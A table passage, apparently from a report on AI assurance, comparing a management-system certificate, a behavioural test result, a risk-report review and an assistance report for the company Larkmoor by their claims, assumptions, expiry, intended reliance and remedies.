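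| Management-system certificate | Larkmoor's system for managing AI meets ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope | The records and staff the auditor sampled are typical | The end of its three-year term, or earlier withdrawal | Customers whose product or office is within the scope | A complaint to the certifier, which can suspend the certificate |
| Behavioural test result | With 95 per cent confidence, version 4 without tools gives harmful answers to at most one in 1,000 requests from a named collection | The requests are independent, the scoring is accurate and the model behaves the same way in use | A new version, prompt, filter, tool or routing rule; new uses or attacks make it a poor guide even if the system is unchanged | People using the same configuration for similar requests | A new test and a corrected result; compensation is unlikely |
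| Review of a risk report | On the evidence available by a stated date, the reviewer agrees that the model's risk is very low | Larkmoor's private information is accurate and the reviewer's judgement is sound | New abilities, uses, incidents or facts about training | The public, as an expert opinion | A published correction; compensation is unlikely |
| Assistance report | The adviser found twelve faults and recommends these repairs | The adviser understood the faults and Larkmoor gave her accurate information | Repairs or other changes to the system | Larkmoor | Larkmoor can pursue the adviser under their contract; outsiders usually have no claim |
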